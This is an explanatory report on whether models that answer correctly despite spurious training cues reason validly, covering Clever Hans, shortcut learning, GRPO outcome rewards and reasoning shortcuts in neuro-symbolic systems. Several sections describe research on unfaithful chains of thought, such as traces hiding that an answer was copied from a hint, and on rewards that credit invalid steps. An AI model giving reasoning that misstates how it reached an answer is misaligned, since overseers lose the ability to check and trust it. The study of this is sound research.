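# When AI models answer correctly despite spurious training data, is their reasoning valid to humans?

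## What is a spurious shortcut, and what makes reasoning valid to a human?

A learning system can give correct answers by means that have little to do with the question. Machine-learning researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans's owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, examined him and correctly concluded that nobody was cheating.

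In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse answered questions by tapping. He kept the questions the same and first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When only Hans could see the number on a card, he tapped it correctly in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the results, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was certainly out of sight, and 89% of 56 when he was in view.

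Hans was responding to small movements by his questioners. They bent forward to watch the hoof, which set him tapping, and jerked their heads upward when the count reached the right number, which made him stop. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. The questioner's head movement was one, because it came at the right moment whenever he knew the sum but has no bearing on what 3 plus 4 is. Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for a correlation with no causal link behind it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word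 and found very few who relied on the causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a person, or could do harm. These reasons are distinct, so a model whose correlations hold on new data may not be using the ones a person would use.

A *shortcut* is a way of reaching answers that relies on a spurious feature or skips steps the task calls for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a neural network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. It had learned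 to use position to tell them apart, whereas a person would have used shape.

Those rearranged pictures are an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses problems produced differently from the training problems, so that cues from the training set may fail. The usual test, on a random held-back part of the same data, could not have exposed the network's rule, because position, shape and even the number of white pixels all give the right answer there. Geirhos and colleagues count a rule as a shortcut only if it fails out of distribution. Their definition therefore requires failure, although some shortcuts keep working for a long time.

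Real data sets contain such cues by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on the same public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both reached excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". The researchers then traced individual decisions to the pixels that contributed most. These showed the horse and its rider in one classifier, a neural network, but in the other, which used an older technique, they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. People had used the collection for years without noticing the tag's effect. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". The neural network also used a shortcut,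 recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.

A model said to generalise well despite shortcuts in its training data may have ignored the spurious feature, as the neural network ignored the tag on the horse pictures, or it may have used a shortcut that still works on the test. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the second case happens often, because test sets tend to contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, and that accuracy then overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

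A fresh test set doesn't always reveal a shortcut either. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though moonlight doesn't cause tides. This correlation is unlikely to break in nature. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if the tester thinks to change the cue that the shortcut relies on.

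A model can also take a shortcut because it has seen many similar problems, without using any stray cue. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school-level word problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may need real multi-step work to solve its next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Accuracy doesn't show which happened.

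### Training a reasoning model

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models that write out steps, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. Their training typically has three stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and picks up facts, worked solutions and accidental regularities together. Developers then train it to imitate good worked solutions. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

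DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one such recipe in detail. It uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

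Training raises the probability of text from attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative advantage, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question because every advantage is zero.

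The formula contains no term for the quality of the steps, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same 1.73 as a correct derivation. This kind of training signal, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, is called an *outcome reward*, whereas a *process reward* depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. DeepSeek deliberately left the steps unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

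An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped the imitation stage, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek restored an imitation stage with thousands of examples in a conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the traces more readable but the model slightly worse at its tasks.

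### Five properties of a solution

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) distinguish reasoning performance, meaning the results a system gets, from reasoning behaviour, meaning how it gets them. A *correct answer* belongs to performance. Behaviour needs dividing further, because people praise reasoning for several different things.

Reasoning is *valid* when each step follows from the premises and earlier steps, and the steps together establish the answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes a step's validity from its utility (its contribution to reaching the right answer), because a step can have either without the other.

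Reasoning is *human-valid* when competent people, after checking it, accept it as establishing the answer. Checking is essential because language models are very good at producing plausible text, a term *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses for text that appears coherent whether or not the underlying reasoning is good. Valid and human-valid reasoning are the same for a small sum but can differ for a long proof, because referees may miss a gap or a sound argument may be longer than anyone will read.

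A reasoning trace is *faithful* when it correctly describes the computation that caused the model's answer, whereas validity concerns the written argument itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the steps be relevant to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that the trace omit no critical cause, and that the steps be sound. The last requirement fits poorly with the others, since they grant that a model can itself reason incorrectly, and a trace could then describe that bad reasoning accurately. Soundness is better treated as part of validity. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many authors also use "faithful" for a trace that merely agrees with the question and with its own earlier steps.

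Reasoning is *legible* if a person can follow and check it with reasonable effort, whether or not it is valid. Training can make reasoning less legible. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models trained only for correctness wrote the least legible traces, scoring 2.1 points below the untrained baseline. However, the drop is small, and another language model judged the legibility.

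A simple arithmetic problem shows how these can differ. Ana buys three notebooks at 4 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? The answer is 8 euros, and a model might write any of the following.

| Written solution | Correct answer | Valid | Human-valid | Faithful | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8." The model did multiply and subtract. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
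| The same text, from a model that copied the 8 from a hint in the prompt. | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "3 × 4 = 14, and 20 − 14 = 8." | yes | no | no | doubtful | yes |
| "Change from a 20-euro note is usually 8, so 8." The model did go by that pattern. | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Divided by 7, 20 leaves 6 and 12 leaves 5, so the change leaves 1. Divided by 3, it leaves 2. From 0 to 20, only 8 does both." The model did work this way. | yes | yes | yes, to a reader who knows remainders | yes | barely |

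The first two solutions are word for word the same, so telling them apart would require removing the hint or looking inside the model. It is unclear whether the solution containing 14 is faithful. The model may have made two mistakes and reported both, in which case the trace is faithful, but more likely the 8 came from something it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The solution that relies on what change "usually" is gives a bad reason but reports it faithfully, which makes it more useful to an auditor than the copied answer with correct arithmetic.

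### Robust answers and valid reasoning

In this report, an answer is *robust* if it stays correct when the spurious cues change, and *fragile* if it does not. Either kind can come with valid or invalid reasoning, which gives four combinations.

A model that multiplies and subtracts to find Ana's change is reasoning validly, and its answers are robust, so it will still be right if she buys four notebooks. If a model relies on the usual amount of change instead, its reasoning is invalid and its answers are fragile, and it will get the four-notebook case wrong. Most research on shortcuts set out to find this kind of failure.

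Valid reasoning can also accompany unreliable answers. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested five models on chains of logical operators such as AND and OR, some given invented names. On chains seven operations deep, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, made 31 errors in which every written step was correct but the final answer was wrong. Strictly, the reasoning in these cases is valid only up to the last line, because the steps lead to a different answer from the one the model gave.

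The remaining combination is robust answers with invalid reasoning. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for it by adding stray fragments of text to word problems, choosing fragments that would spoil a model's reasoning without changing its answer. One problem asks for the total of 9, 5 and 2 balloons. With the fragments added, a small DeepSeek model still answered 16, but its reasoning mistook one fragment for a fourth person with 2 more balloons and reached 18. The researchers had the models state the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. This limits what the experiment proves, but it does show that a correct answer can survive a disturbance that ruins the accompanying explanation.

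Accuracy cannot reveal this combination, even on out-of-distribution tests. The first question is therefore how often a model that gives robust answers, despite being trained on data with spurious features, also reasons in a way that competent people would accept after checking it. The second is whether the training that makes answers robust also improves the reasoning.

Whether the reasoning is valid hardly matters for Ana's change, since anyone can count the coins. It matters when nobody can check the answer independently. In Pfungst's tests, Hans was right 98% of the time about cards his questioner had read and 8% of the time about cards nobody had read, so he was reliable only when the questioner already knew the answer. A robust shortcut would not fail so completely, but a reader given invalid reasoning can still rely only on the model's record on problems that somebody could check,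 and hope the new problem resembles them. Valid reasoning lets the reader confirm a new answer without trusting the model. In mathematics, a valid proof is enough, whatever produced it. But a trace rarely proves anything in medicine, so a doctor also needs to know whether the model based its answer on the symptoms the trace cites or on a spurious correlation.

Researchers disagree about how far current models fall short. In July 2026 the journalist John Pavlus interviewed several of them for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. None denied that the models produce important results, and two months earlier an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. They disagreed about how the models produce these results. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose own study found models solving visual puzzles by surface-level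 shortcuts, said that writing a trace improves the answers, but that the trace need not be faithful and much of its text can be removed without loss. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the trace helps the way mumbling helps a person jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the opposite, that "the model is reasoning like a human would." He attributed Apple's earlier negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

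Some of this disagreement comes from people discussing different properties. A proof that mathematicians have checked and accepted is valid to humans whatever happened inside the model, so Kambhampati's doubts about traces do not apply to it. But the proof is not evidence that the trace was faithful. Mitchell said that whether the difference matters depends on the use. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, without knowing how it arrives at its predictions. But she said that researchers who want to trust a model, including in fields where results are hard to verify, want the right answer for the right reason.

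As evidence of human-like reasoning, Bubeck said that OpenAI had published the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But according to Quanta Magazine, the company had published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw traces of their reasoning models private. Outsiders can check whether the published argument is valid, but not whether the model reached its answer that way.

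## Can correct answers alone show that a model uses the concepts we intended?

Nobody has a full list of the concepts a large language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether they are the right ones. Neuro-symbolic systems are simpler. A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into named concepts, and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. People choose the names and write the rules before training starts. Even if the rules and the answers are correct, the network may have learned the wrong concepts. For these systems, researchers can say fairly exactly when correct answers are not enough to show that the concepts are right.

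*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure a *reasoning shortcut*: the system gives correct labels using concepts whose meanings do not match their names. The source tag on the horse pictures was an accident of data collection, but a reasoning shortcut can arise even from clean, complete data and correct rules, because the rules may allow several ways to reach the same label.

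### How wrong concepts give right labels

The *concept extractor*, the system's neural network, takes an image and outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The *rules*, written β below, take a combination of concepts and return a label. Developers usually train the system on labels alone, because paying people to mark every concept in every image is expensive. Training therefore corrects the extractor only when its concepts lead to a wrong label.

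Let g stand for the combination of concepts truly present in an image, and α(g) for the combination that the extractor reports. An extractor with the intended concepts has α(g) = g throughout. A wrong map α still gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Applying the rules to the wrong concepts must give the same label as applying them to the true ones. A map that meets this condition and the true map both reach the best possible training score, so the labels give no reason to prefer the true map.

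Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST-Add, a standard exercise in which the system sees two handwritten digits and must give their sum. Suppose the training set has only two examples, "4 and 5 give 9" and "3 and 2 give 5", and the network reads each digit separately. Reading every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. A network that learned these wrong readings would answer 4 instead of 7 when given a 4 and a 3.

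In all, 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. The value for 4 can be anything from 0 to 9, which fixes the value for 5, and the value for 3 can be anything from 0 to 5, which fixes the value for 2, giving 10 × 6 combinations. Adding the example "5 and 5 give 10" excludes the network above, which would answer 12. Any network that gets this example right must read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4, which leaves six readings that differ only on 3 and 2. A fourth example, "5 and 3 give 8", leaves only the true reading, because 3 must then be 3 and 2 must be 2.

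Extra data of this kind cannot fix a system whose rules never separate two concepts. For example, a self-driving car might have the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go" and an extractor that swaps the two concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagined reusing the trained concepts in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

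| On the road | What the swapped system reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule, in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | goes, correctly | goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stops, correctly | stops, but should go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stops, correctly | goes, but should stop |
| Both | Both | stops, correctly | stops, correctly |

Under the ordinary rule, the car is right in all four possible cases, so the swap would go undetected even with an exhaustive training set and an exhaustive test set that included new streets and weather. The error appears only when someone changes the rules or reuses the concepts for another task, as in the ambulance, where it sends the vehicle towards a pedestrian.

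When the car stops for a pedestrian, though, it explains the stop by reporting a red light. The report is accurate as a record of the computation, since the detector named "red light" did cause the stop, but a passenger would take it as a statement about the road, and that statement is false. The logic is valid but a premise is false, so a person who checked the steps would accept the reasoning unless they also looked at the photograph. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but the proof would be about red lights, because that is what the detector responds to. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) traces the problem to the interface between the network and the rules, where each symbol's meaning in the network has to be compatible with what the people who wrote the rules meant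 by it.

Trained networks do end up with wrong concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (*Right for the Right Reasons*, 2025) trained four standard systems on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the addition task that includes only some pairs of digits. The systems were given only the sums as labels, and they identified between 3% and 13% of the digits correctly, about as many as guessing would.

### Four causes

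Whether a task allows reasoning shortcuts depends on its rules, the combinations of concepts covered by the training data, the maps the network can learn, and the training objective.

The rules that turn concepts into labels matter most in deciding whether correct answers show that a model uses the intended concepts. With two yes-or-no concepts, each worth 1 or 0, a label equal to twice the first plus the second is different for each of the four combinations. If the label only records whether at least one concept is present, three combinations share a label, and the network can confuse them without getting a label wrong. The number of wrong maps from true combinations to the ones the network recognizes grows very fast with such sharing, because M combinations with the same label can be mapped to one another in M^M ways. For example, if a car may go only when it sees a green light, no red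 light and no pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". With complete data, 7^7 = 823,543 maps then give perfect labels, but only one of them identifies every combination correctly.

Trained networks learn some of these maps more often than others. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) looked for them in models trained on digit arithmetic from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 to measure reasoning shortcuts. Xu found 94 cases in which a model misread digits in a way the theory counts as a shortcut. All 94 involved products equal to zero, where one zero makes the other digit irrelevant. When Xu changed the arithmetic so that 7 behaved like zero, every shortcut involved 7 instead. The rules thus determined where the shortcuts occurred, but training also made them more frequent, since label-preserving errors were about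 50% more common than the models' ordinary misreadings would produce by chance.

In the digit example, adding two more sums to the training data removed 59 wrong readings. Wider coverage helps only if some combination in the data would get a different label under the wrong map, and for the ordinary driving rule no combination would.

A network with fewer possible maps from inputs to concepts has fewer ways to get the concepts wrong. If it takes in both digits at once, it can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. Reading each digit separately rules out this error. Marconato and colleagues work out a small case with two bits, where the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that sees the bits together has 16 possible maps that get every label right. If it must treat each bit separately and in the same way, only two remain, the true one and the one that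 swaps 0 and 1.

The training objective can also penalise some wrong maps. For instance, developers may require the network to redraw the image from its concepts. A network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 then fails, because 4 could stand for either digit. But the wrong reading in the digit example passes, because it gives each of the four digits a different value. Some objectives make the problem worse. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that trivially satisfy a logical constraint when it is their main source of supervision. If the only requirement is that a pedestrian implies a stop, a network can meet it by never detecting pedestrians.

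### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

A system that fits the labels perfectly, given unlimited data, must have the intended concepts if each image shows definite concepts, those concepts determine the label, and no wrong map of the kind counted above exists. This theorem, which Marconato and colleagues take from 2025 work by Bortolotti and others, needs one further condition. When a system divides its confidence between two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels, it must be less confident in its label than it would be with one combination alone. Systems that use probabilistic logic meet this condition, but some that use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, do not.

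The negative result depends on how many combinations of concepts a label rules out, on average over the training data. In the driving task with eight combinations, "go" rules out seven and "stop" rules out one, so if half the images are labeled "go", the average is four. To identify the concepts, every label would have to rule out seven. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that whenever the average is below this maximum and the network can learn any map, some extractor gets every label right while its error on the concepts has no upper limit, however many labels there are. Their measure of error sets no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes.

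Restricting the network can restore the guarantee that correct answers come from the intended concepts. Wang and colleagues studied the case where one network reads each of k inputs separately, as in addition with k digits. The guarantee requires that k copies of one concept always give a different label from k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, since 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 differ, but the task with two bits does not, since a pair of 0s and a pair of 1s both get the label 0. If the condition holds and the data include such repeated concepts, low label error ensures low concept error, though concept error can still be as large as roughly the k-th root of label error. For pairs of digits, leaving constants aside, a system that gets 1% of its sums wrong might misread 10% of its digits.

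These theorems would be most useful if developers could check their conditions before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that this is hard in general, because deciding that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a shortcut can quickly prove it exists by showing the wrong map, but no one knows a general way to prove quickly that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest set of corrections that removes them all is NP-hard.

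Those are worst cases, and the check is often easy on actual benchmarks. Takemura and colleagues' check took about half a second at most on eight rsbench tasks. When they also required every detector to stand for a different concept, two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts left, but the two driving tasks had at least 10,000, the point at which the search stopped. Both driving figures are rough because the researchers used a handful of synthetic examples, and the full training data might rule out more shortcuts. Xu also points out that the one-to-one requirement has no natural meaning for a list of yes-or-no detectors. Xu found that the researchers' definition of symmetry between shortcuts does not fit the four benchmarks outside digit arithmetic, though the hardness proofs don't depend on that definition.

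### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. How many labels this takes depends on the task. In one example from Takemura and colleagues, four detectors should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do too. Eight one-to-one readings fit these rules. Fixing the meaning of the first detector cuts them to two, and fixing the second leaves one. But in a driving task with 21 detectors, their repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 to remove the shortcuts. In the worst case, even one label per concept is not enough, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and go wrong on the others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Developers can have a large pretrained model supply the labels, but such models misidentify even basic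 concepts.

Training on several tasks with shared concepts also narrows the possible readings, but each task needs labels, and the choice of tasks matters. In the digit example, suppose the network must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second. The reading that turned 3 into 1 and 2 into 4 now fails, but one that reads 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 passes, with 4 and 5 still read as 3 and 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend predicting the product along with the sum, and state that this leaves only the true reading. That isn't quite right with just these two training examples. A network can swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both without changing the sum or the product, so four readings remain, and adding the comparison task leaves only the true one.

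Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to make better use of very few labels by using prototypes. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and averages the points of each concept's labelled examples to get that concept's prototype. If a new image's point is close to a prototype, the network gives that concept a high probability. During training, the rules and the distances to the prototypes together determine how the points move. If each concept's images form their own separate cluster, one labelled example per concept cuts the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every image would.

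They compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores below measure how well DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, identified the digits, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Concept score (F1) |
|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.04 |
| Sums, and redrawing the image | 0.07 |
| Sums, and a reward for using all concepts evenly | 0.01 |
| Sums, and labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 |
| All three additions together | 0.98 |
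| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 |

The three additions worked together but not alone. With another system, Semantic Loss, the same combination reached only 0.35, while prototypes reached 0.98. Prototypes had a smaller advantage on a task with coloured shapes, scoring 0.94 against 0.91 for pretraining on the labelled images, so most of the gain came from having labels. The prototype score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

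Real driving scenes were much harder. After the researchers labelled all 21 concepts in 126 dashcam images, prototypes raised the concept score from 0.08 to 0.16, and scores varied between runs by about as much as their average. The network merged fewer different concepts into one but still got most of them wrong. Marconato and colleagues list no remedy that has removed all shortcuts from this task.

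If a shortcut only swaps concepts, developers who discover it can rename the detectors. Renaming doesn't help when the extractor has merged the concepts, because the output of a single detector that responds to both pedestrians and red lights doesn't show which is present. Another proposal, in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), is to train on task labels alone but favour concept combinations that agree with background facts about how the concepts relate. This saves annotation, but someone still has to supply the facts.

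Where ambiguity remains, a system can at least report it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines the goal as spreading probability evenly over the concept combinations that fit the data equally well. Most systems can't do this because they treat concepts as independent. In the task with two bits, a system given 1 and 0 should assign 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1". If it sets each bit to 50% independently, it also assigns 25% to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong label.

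A method called bears avoids this problem by training five to ten extractors and encouraging them to differ. They still give the same answers about green lights, because the labels determine what a green light is, but their answers differ about pedestrians and red lights. A newer method, NeSyDM, obtains similar or better results with a single, more elaborate network. Both methods show people which concepts to distrust and where a concept label would help most, but neither removes the shortcut. In tests, labelling guided this way fixed concepts with fewer annotations than ordinary ways of choosing what to label.

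### What carries over to language models

A language model has no fixed list of concepts and no separate set of rules that every answer must pass through. Without these, we cannot write down a map α or count anything definite, so the guarantees above do not apply. Marconato and colleagues leave open whether such models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and expect that deciding this would require extending the theory.

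The underlying argument still applies to outcome rewards, which depend only on a model's answers. If two methods give the same answers on every training problem, the reward cannot favour the intended one. The model's design or earlier learning may favour it, but the correct answers would not be evidence that the model uses it.

Systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts are a closer analogy, and they can go wrong in more ways. For example, a system might learn to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd from training pairs that are even with even, odd with odd, and odd followed by even. If it codes even as 0 and odd as 1 and learns to subtract the second from the first, it answers every training pair correctly. But when an even digit is followed by an odd one, it answers −1 instead of 1. Labelling its concepts would not help, because they are already correct. Bortolotti and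 colleagues found that the standard remedies, including concept labels and additional tasks, were not enough to remove the errors that arise when concepts and rules are learned together.

Language models behave similarly. Marconato and colleagues imagine asking a model to name the Orange Free State city where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The model is meant to identify Tolkien as the author and then recall his birthplace, but it can answer "Bloemfontein" from the words "Orange Free State" alone. Jiang and Bansal reported in 2019 that models trained on a popular set of such questions often answered by matching keywords. In 2025 Stein and colleagues asked language models to extract concepts from a problem and write a program that used them. Accuracy was high even though some of the concepts did not correspond to anything real in the input.

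Broad training probably protects language models from the crudest confusions. A model that swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" would make mistakes across a vast number of texts and picture captions, which work like the extra tasks and concept labels described above. Marconato and colleagues consider this protection plausible, but they also cite tests in which models trained on images and text failed to recognise simple visual concepts.

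Even if a language model uses the concepts we intended, that is weaker evidence of valid reasoning than it would be for most neuro-symbolic systems. Those systems compute the label from the concepts they report, whatever those concepts mean. A language model's answer doesn't have to depend on the steps it writes, so a model with sound concepts can still write invalid reasoning.

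## Does making a model robust to spurious features also make its reasoning valid?

The usual defence against a spurious feature is to train a model until it answers correctly even when the feature points to the wrong answer. This can remove a particular shortcut, but it is harder to tell whether the reasoning also improves, because most studies score only the answers, and the few that look at reasoning measure something narrower than validity.

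### Average risk and worst-group risk

Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the word "always" tends to appear in those whose answer is no. A model that relies only on this word would do as follows.

| Question | Right answer | Number of questions | Cue-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "always" | no | 450 | all right |
| Lacks "always" | yes | 450 | all right |
| Contains "always" | yes | 50 | all wrong |
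| Lacks "always" | no | 50 | all wrong |

The model scores 90% overall and 0% on the 100 questions where the cue misleads. Its *average risk*, the error rate over all the questions, is 0.1. Its *worst-group risk*, the highest error rate in any one of the four groups, is 1. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two, here 0.9, to measure how far a model relies on the cue. A model that reads the questions and gets 85% right in every group has no gap, since both its risks are 0.15. But ordinary training minimises average risk, so it favours the model that looks for "always".

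In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues proposed minimising the worst-group risk instead, a method called Group DRO. In the example, it would favour the model that reads the questions, because its worst-group risk is 0.15, compared with 1 for the other model. But someone must first sort the training examples into groups, so they must already know the cue. In the same year, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, or IRM. It trains a model on several environments in which the cue correlates with the answer to different degrees, and penalises the model for relying on patterns that do not hold in all of them.

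Both methods evaluate only a model's answers. If a model stops relying on "always" but finds another cue that works in all four groups, its worst-group risk is zero and neither method penalizes it. The driving system that swapped pedestrians and red lights also had a worst-group risk of zero under its ordinary rule, no matter how the groups were defined.

### Learning to deduce

Logic puzzles are a good place to test whether robust answers come from the right procedure, because everyone agrees on the right procedure. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used puzzles made of facts ("Alice is kind"), rules ("if kind and calm, then brave") and a question ("is Alice brave?"). Each puzzle can be solved by applying the rules to the facts, adding whatever follows, and repeating until the statement in question appears or nothing new does. The puzzles needed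 up to six rounds.

The researchers gave the puzzles to BERT, an older language model that only had to output true or false. They first set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one round of deduction. This version solved every puzzle that needed up to ten rounds, so BERT had the capacity to do the task properly. They then trained BERT in the normal way on puzzles from one of two generators. A "rules-first" generator drew facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. An "answers-first" generator decided which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules to fit. Either generator could in principle produce any puzzle in the set.

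| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No rounds needed | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Rules-first, rule count balanced | Answers-first | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.1% | 68.1% |

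BERT was nearly perfect on puzzles from the generator it was trained on and sometimes little better than chance on puzzles from the other generator. Training it on both kinds of puzzle produced high scores on each, but accuracy on six-round puzzles fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first generator.

One of the cues was the number of rules. Among rules-first puzzles with 38 rules, the statement was true in 49.9% of cases, and among those with 80 rules it was true in 92.7%. This cue comes from the logic of the puzzles, not from careless data collection. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true statements. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for puzzles with up to 80 rules. Accuracy on the hardest answers-first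 puzzles then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below the roughly 95% that BERT reached on puzzles generated the same way as its training data.

Removing the remaining cues in the same way soon requires generating too many puzzles. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are true, balancing them without shrinking the data set requires generating at least 0.5 ÷ (1 − p) times as many puzzles. For puzzles with 15 facts, p is about 0.91, so the researchers would need 5.5 times as many. For those that also have a certain average rule length, p is 0.975 and the factor is 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raises p to 0.991 and the factor to 55.6.

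Zhang and colleagues measured only answers, since BERT wrote no reasoning steps, but their conclusion that it had not learned to reason is still fair. Correct deduction gives the same result whichever generator produced the puzzle, so a model that fails on one generator's puzzles must be doing something else. Passing both tests would not show that a model reasons correctly, because it could be using a cue that both generators share.

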